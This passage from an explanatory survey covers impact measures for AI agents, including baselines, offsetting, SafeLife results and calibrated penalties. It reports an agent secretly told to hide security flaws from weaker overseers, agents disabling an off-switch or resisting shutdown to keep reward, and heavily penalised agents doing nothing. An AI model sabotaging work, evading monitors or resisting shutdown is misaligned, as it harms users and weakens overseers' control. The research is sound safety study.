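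The division also makes the penalty depend on a constant that would otherwise cancel. If episodes never end, adding the same constant to all the random reward functions doesn't change the differences in value between actions, but it does change the scaled penalty. Suppose doing nothing is worth 10 and an action lowers this to 8, so the scaled penalty is 2/10, or 0.2. A constant that raises both values by 10 reduces the scaled penalty to 2/20, or 0.1. Dividing by the penalty for some mild action, which Turner and colleagues also suggest, avoids this.

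### When the agent should undo its own actions

The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to offset, including some that people want. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With simulated futures, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. If the measure also counts increases, closing the door adds a further penalty, because it saves a vase that would break if the agent did nothing at that moment.

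The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, since the vase is intact in a world where the agent never acted. The 2020 paper therefore recommends returning to this baseline. The designer would then keep the agent from putting a rescued vase back on the belt by rewarding every state in which the vase is intact, instead of rewarding the rescue once. The paper argues that this is reasonable to ask of designers, because keeping the vase intact is part of the task.

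*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises several objections to preventing offsetting by rewarding the agent in states where the task is finished. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of staying in those states. Many tasks give rewards along the way and have no distinct finished state. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task also has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues conclude that none of the existing baselines separates wanted from unwanted offsetting. They say the agent should undo changes that were only a means to the task, such as opening a door, and keep those that were its purpose, such as saving a vase from breaking. Comparing states alone can't make that distinction, because it depends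 on what the designer wants.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the result with what would have happened if it had done nothing since the plan began. The agent would then close the door on its way out but have no reason to reverse something it did long ago, which could do serious harm because other people may have since made decisions that rely on the change. The compromise still allows unwanted offsetting within a plan, and it misses effects that appear after the plan ends.

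Despite the disagreement, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, because this baseline penalises each action only once and does not penalise doing nothing.

### SafeLife

The grid worlds above are tiny, and each contains one planned opportunity to misbehave. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Green patterns earn no points but are easy to destroy by accident, and some levels contain "spawners" that keep producing yellow cells at random.

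SafeLife's safety score uses an inaction baseline. It measures how far the average positions of the green cells differ between 1,000 states sampled from a run without the agent and 1,000 sampled after the agent stops. Comparing single states would be misleading, because a small change can make the later state of the grid completely different. An untouched level scores 0 and complete destruction scores 1, but the score can exceed 1 if the agent causes extra green cells to grow. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh give an example with seven green cells, in which one careless placement produces a score of 4/7. The baseline can't encourage offsetting as long as developers use the score only for testing, as Wainwright and Eckersley advise.

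Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On static levels where the agent had to build patterns, a penalty weight of 1 reduced damage to green cells from 0.35 to 0.21, but also reduced the share of the task completed from 0.48 to 0.42. The next table shows the results for removing patterns on levels with spawners. Random variation alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1.

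| Penalty weight | Share of task completed | Average steps | Side effects on green cells | Side effects on yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At penalty weights of 0.5 and 1, the agents disrupted the yellow patterns almost completely, because every new cell counted as a departure from the starting state. In otherwise empty regions, such an agent would destroy the spawners rather than let them produce anything. This is the sushi problem in agents that learned with neural networks on randomly generated levels. At a weight of 1.5, the agent caused almost no damage but completed little, if any, of its task.

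Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents on SafeLife with an attainable-utility penalty that compares each action with a noop. The penalty used a single reward function, which a neural network derived from random exploration. On building levels with spawners, agents with this penalty earned 111 per cent of the reward of an agent without a penalty and caused 39 per cent of the side effects. An agent with a starting-state penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

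The results were less one-sided on static levels. When the task was to remove patterns, the attainable-utility penalty prevented only about a quarter of the side effects. The starting-state penalty did much better, though it earned less reward. It counts changed cells, which is close to what the safety score measures when nothing else moves.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because one penalty counted changed cells and the other measured attainable utility. The attainable-utility penalty also used the one-step comparison that had failed the off-switch test. Neither SafeLife study trained agents with the inaction baseline from the start, and SafeLife takes points back when an agent undoes its work, so these experiments provide little evidence about offsetting.

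## What counts as doing nothing

Both inaction baselines compare the actual world with one in which the agent did nothing, so they need a default policy, a rule for what the agent would have done instead. A cleaning robot can stand still, but it is less obvious what doing nothing means for an agent that is already driving a car.

### Four defaults

The simplest default is a noop at every step. Krakovna and colleagues define a noop as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. For an agent that writes text, Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string. A robot's noop needs a more detailed definition. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), which concerns robot policies that follow instructions, defines doing nothing as keeping the arm still and the gripper open. One method in the paper trains the policy to do this whenever the instruction specifies no task. This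 default is harmless when the gripper is empty, but a robot holding a vase would drop it.

The baseline in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) is a world in which the AI was never successfully switched on. In the paper's example, the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares what it expects if the signal arrived with what it expects if the gas blocked it. The chance of blocking must be above zero, because otherwise the second expectation is undefined.

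A world where the AI is not switched on differs from one where it runs but takes no action (a noop), because an agent's presence alone can change what people do. Armstrong and Levinstein would therefore seal the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. They also note that if the signal to switch it on failed, people would probably try again, and the AI would soon be running in the comparison world too.

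A designer can also write a safe policy by hand. For a car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, but add that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes the action that serves the same intent while committing to as little as possible in the outside world. Saving an email as a draft instead of sending it might qualify. A contract fixes this default in advance so that the operator can't see the price of an action and then pick the default that makes it cheapest.

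The last option is to hand every decision to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* attributes this default to a 2021 post by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed judging an agent against one that always delegates. This default requires a person who can take over at any moment, and its safety depends on how safe that person's decisions are.

### The driver who lets go of the wheel

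Lindner and colleagues object that doing nothing can be disastrous. An agent driving on a highway, for example, would probably crash if it took no action. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't help if the agent took over from a human while the car was already moving.

If doing nothing would lead to disaster, an impact measure doesn't penalize the agent for other damage that the disaster would have caused. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving a car on a winding road, where a noop (taking no action) at any point leads to a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have ruined the interior anyway. If the measure also counts increases in what the agent can achieve, keeping the car on the road is a large departure from the default. Simulating noops after both the agent's action and the default removes most of this difference,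 but only because the car soon crashes in both futures.

Lindner and colleagues make a related complaint about these simulated futures. An agent that jumps can't plan its landing if the simulation assumes it does nothing after taking off. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead. But this could bring back the off-switch problem from Turner and colleagues' experiments, where the penalty for disabling the switch almost vanished because the comparison agent could disable it one step later.

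In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reply that the default doesn't need to be safe. It is meant to represent what would happen anyway, so that the agent isn't penalised for outcomes it didn't cause. By this reasoning, the eaten sushi is not the agent's side effect, and neither is a much worse outcome that would have happened by default.

This reply works well for the sushi but badly for the car. The car crashes under a noop only because the human left the driving to the agent, so most people would say the agent causes the crash if it stops steering. If nobody had switched the agent on, the human would still be driving and the coffee would be safe. So Armstrong and Levinstein's default gives the right answer here, but a noop doesn't.

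### Future tasks

The 2020 paper supports its reply with a theorem about the future-task method. The method assumes that side effects matter because people may later want something else from the same environment, so it rewards the agent for remaining able to reach other goals. The basic reward is proportional to the average of γᴺ over all possible goals, where N is the number of steps needed to reach a goal from the actual state.

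The basic reward encourages the agent to interfere. Suppose the world has two states and moves irreversibly from the first to the second unless the agent prevents it. Under the paper's formula with γ = 0.99, the agent prevents the change unless the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the first to be the future goal.

To fix this, the method also simulates the default policy from the start of the episode and counts the steps N′ to the same goal from the state it reaches. The reward becomes proportional to

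γ^max(N, N′).

With γ = 0.9, suppose the default leaves a goal N′ = 5 steps away. An agent 7 steps away earns 0.48, and one 5 steps away earns 0.59. An agent only 2 steps away also earns 0.59, so it gains nothing by bringing the goal closer than the default would. If the goal is unreachable under the default, N′ is infinite and the reward is zero whatever the agent does.

In a deterministic environment, this provably removes the incentive to interfere. Because max(N, N′) is never smaller than N′, no policy can earn more than γ^N′ for any goal at any step. An agent that follows the default policy is always in the default state, so it earns exactly γ^N′. Therefore, no policy can beat the default when there is no task reward. The method also gives the same incentives as a relative reachability penalty in deterministic environments.

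The method also reduced side effects. In the hardest grid world, the agent collects three coins and can push three boxes into irrecoverable positions. An agent without the future-task reward caused 3 side effects per episode. With a neural network estimating that reward, the average was 1.04.

The theorem shows that the agent won't interfere with the default policy, but not that the default is worth leaving alone. The proof requires a deterministic environment but places no conditions on the default policy, so it also holds for a default that wrecks everything. If that default leaves no goal reachable, the future-task reward is zero for every policy, and the agent has no reason to preserve anything.

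Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of default outside the scope of their paper. They acknowledge that the choice is often not obvious, and that being switched off is hard to express as a policy if the environment has no noop action.

Their default also starts at the beginning of the episode, so it allows both wanted offsetting, such as closing the door, and unwanted offsetting. Rewarding finished states gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, so Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph of the task instead. The agent could then undo anything that the graph doesn't show as a consequence of reaching its goal. The designer would need to know the graph, and the idea doesn't yet cover tasks without a distinct goal state.

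### When every action has a large impact

Even when doing nothing is harmless, it can be hard to use as a baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Alice wins instead of Bob, partly because the AI serves the voter apricots instead of biscuits. Serving apricots therefore changed the government, compared with the world in which the AI did nothing.

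Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty strong enough to prevent real harm may then stop the agent from acting at all, while a weaker one may not prevent the harm. They distinguish typical actions, such as moving, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. Blocking atypical actions does little damage, but an agent that can't move is useless. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because the agent foresees more of the changes its movements will cause.

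Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to compare probabilities instead of single outcomes. They describe the world by a large number of coarse variables, perhaps billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their penalty is

max | P(v | switched on) − P(v | not switched on) |,

where the maximum runs over all combinations v of values for these variables. Suppose the only relevant variable is the winner, and the AI can predict only that apricots raise Alice's chance from 50 to 50.1 per cent. The penalty is then 0.001. If the AI had rigged the election, it would be 0.5.

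This remedy conflicts with the aim of leaving other people's actions alone. In the earlier example, a person knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. An agent could always stop the person and then break the vase itself 10 per cent of the time, without changing the probability of a broken vase. Making random events turn out the same way in both worlds prevents this but brings back the problem of the voter's breakfast.

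Armstrong and Levinstein also doubt that a designer can find the right penalty strength by starting high and lowering it slowly. The agent might do nothing for a million steps and become dangerous at the next one. There may be no safe value, because news that the AI had done anything could affect future AI development and economic policy. *RLVP* (2026) reports the harmless end of this range in training. Task success fell to zero on every random seed when agents were trained on a penalty with no reward for the outcome.

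One proposal gets useful work out of low-impact systems by choosing a false default. Two AIs must aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each supplies one of the two coordinates and cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so supplying a correct coordinate has little impact. In fact both AIs are on, so the laser hits. The method fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

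### Calibrating the penalty during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the strength of the penalty while the agent works. At each step, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U(a). One of the candidates is a baseline action a₀, such as deferring to a human. Several weaker overseers then score every candidate, and the penalty is

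Δ(a) = Σ | qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀) |,

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λ · Δ(a). Since the penalty counts absolute differences, it also applies to an action that the overseers consider better than the baseline.

After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λ ← λ + η · (ℓ − α).

Here α is the loss rate the designer will accept and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a full loss raises λ by 0.285 and a safe step lowers it by 0.015, so 19 safe steps offset one full loss.

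The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After n steps, the average loss equals α + (λₙ − λ₀)/(ηn), where λ₀ is the starting weight and λₙ the current one. Let λ* be the weight above which the agent always takes the baseline action. Overman and Bayati assume that this action causes no loss, so λ falls whenever it is above λ* and can never exceed λ* + η. Therefore

average loss ≤ α + ( (λ* − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / n.

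The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. For α = 0.05, λ* = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, it is 0.16 after 100 steps and 0.061 after 1,000. The proof also assumes that the states and actions are finite in number, that the system observes every loss, and that the overseers' scores distinguish every alternative from the baseline. If an action has a utility advantage of 0.5 over the baseline and a penalty of 0.1, λ must reach 5 to stop it, and if the penalty is zero, no value of λ can stop it.

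The main experiment used 300 real software issues. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each, with small, medium and large budgets. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the large-budget patch. Ten instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch. The small-budget patch, which never contained a planted flaw, served as the baseline action. The last column, calculated from these results, gives the expected share of issues solved by a system that ignores the overseers. That system picks at random between the small- and large-budget patches, with the odds set to give the same rate of flawed patches.

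| Target rate α (%) | Flawed patches accepted (%) | Issues solved (%) | Issues solved by a random mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| 20 | 17.0 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| 25 | 21.0 | 19.7 | 18.5 |
| No penalty | 55.0 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

The system stayed close to its targets, but the overseers contributed little. It solved only about one to four more issues out of 300 than the random mixture. Most of the control came from how often the system fell back on the baseline. In a repeat with GPT-5.4 as the agent and a target of 10 per cent, the rate was 12.2 per cent with one overseer and 9.7 per cent with ten.

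The online updates are still useful because nobody would know the right odds for a random mixture in advance. In another test, the chance of a planted flaw jumped from 20 to 80 per cent and later fell back. With a target of 5 per cent, the system accepted flawed patches at rates of 6.7, 6.1 and 3.8 per cent in the three phases. A majority vote with an adjustable threshold let the rate rise to 18.2 per cent in the middle phase.

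### If the baseline action does harm

The guarantee still holds if the baseline action causes some loss, as long as its average loss over every stretch of some fixed length is at most α. Above α, the updates work in the wrong direction, because harm from the baseline action leads the agent to take that action more often. The driver, for example, would let go of the wheel more often after each accident. Suppose the target is 5 per cent and the baseline action does harm 20 per cent of the time. Once λ is above λ*, the agent always takes this action, and λ rises by 0.15η per step on average. The agent is then likely to keep doing harm at a rate of 20 per cent, even if a safe alternative is available at every step.

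Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing the baseline action on the coding task, and the rates ranged from 9.8 to 11.1 per cent against a target of 10. They take this as a sign that the choice isn't critical. But at least two of the three patches were always free of planted flaws, so the test provides little evidence about cases where the fallback is worse than the target allows.

The second experiment used text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical actions. These games have no noop action, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that number, which gave the baseline action zero loss. In one game, targets of 5, 10 and 15 per cent gave violation rates of 6.2, 10.9 and 12.7 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent without a penalty. At the 15 per cent target, the agent earned about as much reward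 as it did without the penalty.

This loss makes the guarantee relative to the options in each situation. If every option involves harm, the least harmful one counts as safe. An agent could also make a choice that adds no loss at the time but leads to a situation with only bad options, and the loss would not count the harm there. The stepwise inaction baseline has the same weakness when it treats the results of earlier actions as given.

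Overman and Bayati concede that specifying a harmless baseline can be difficult. They also say that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

### Telling a broken vase from a catastrophe

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses doing nothing as a baseline for judging outcomes rather than for penalising actions. Its first reference point, baseline value, is the total reward expected under the designer's true preferences if nobody deploys the agent. The world then changes according to its own rule, which is separate from anything the agent could do, including a noop. Performance below baseline value is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, since a robot that breaks a vase also falls below it.

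A second reference point supplies the scale. Orthogonal value is the expected total reward of a course of events that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. Formally, these events come from the simplest probability distribution that is independent of the preferences, where simplest means that the shortest computer program describes it. The degree of catastrophe is

(baseline value − performance) / (baseline value − orthogonal value).

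The degree is 0 for an agent that makes no difference and 1 for an agent that leaves the world suiting people only as well as an arbitrary world would. Adding a constant to every reward shifts all three values equally, so the degree does not change.

The paper calculates both values for a grid of 48 by 48 squares. One randomly chosen square is good and another is bad, and the reward depends on the distance to each. Past human activity has brought the world near the good square, and continuing activity tends to bring it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8. The orthogonal value is 0 because good and bad cancel on average for events unrelated to the two squares. If breaking a vase reduced value by 0.05 on this scale, its degree would be about 0.006.

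The result depends heavily on what would happen without the agent. Of the 7.8, about 4.1 comes from the present state of the world and 3.7 from the improvements that people are expected to make. An agent that froze the world would score 4.1, a degree of 0.47. The same agent would have done no harm if measured against the starting state.

The paper gives a more intuitive example from the computer game Minecraft, in which a player has spent a long time building a city out of blocks. One very short program describes a world of random blocks, and another describes a world of only air. Neither world contains the city, so a drop to orthogonal value would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. Orthogonal value is still well above the worst possible outcome, because these worlds are unlikely to contain the buildings the player most detests.

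The argument is informal and depends on the programming language. Someone could construct a language in which the shortest program produces the ideal city, and orthogonal value would then be excellent. The paper dismisses such languages as pathological, but does not explain why simple worlds would be bad in the languages people use.

The choice of reference points is also recent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), an earlier paper by the same authors, measured catastrophe against the best result that an "uninformed policy" can achieve, meaning one with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. The standard example is a randomly initialised neural network. For the car on the highway, the two conventions give very different baselines, because an uninformed policy would probably crash, whereas without the agent a person would be driving.

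Performance in this definition is also an average over everything the designer is uncertain about, including which agent the design process will produce. Suppose a design has a 1 per cent chance of reducing value from the baseline to orthogonal value and otherwise makes no difference. Its degree of harm is 0.01, the same as for a design that is certain to do a hundredth of that damage. If, in the other 99 per cent of cases, the design instead brings a benefit worth 2 per cent of the gap between baseline and orthogonal value, its average performance is above the baseline, so the definition doesn't count it as harmful.
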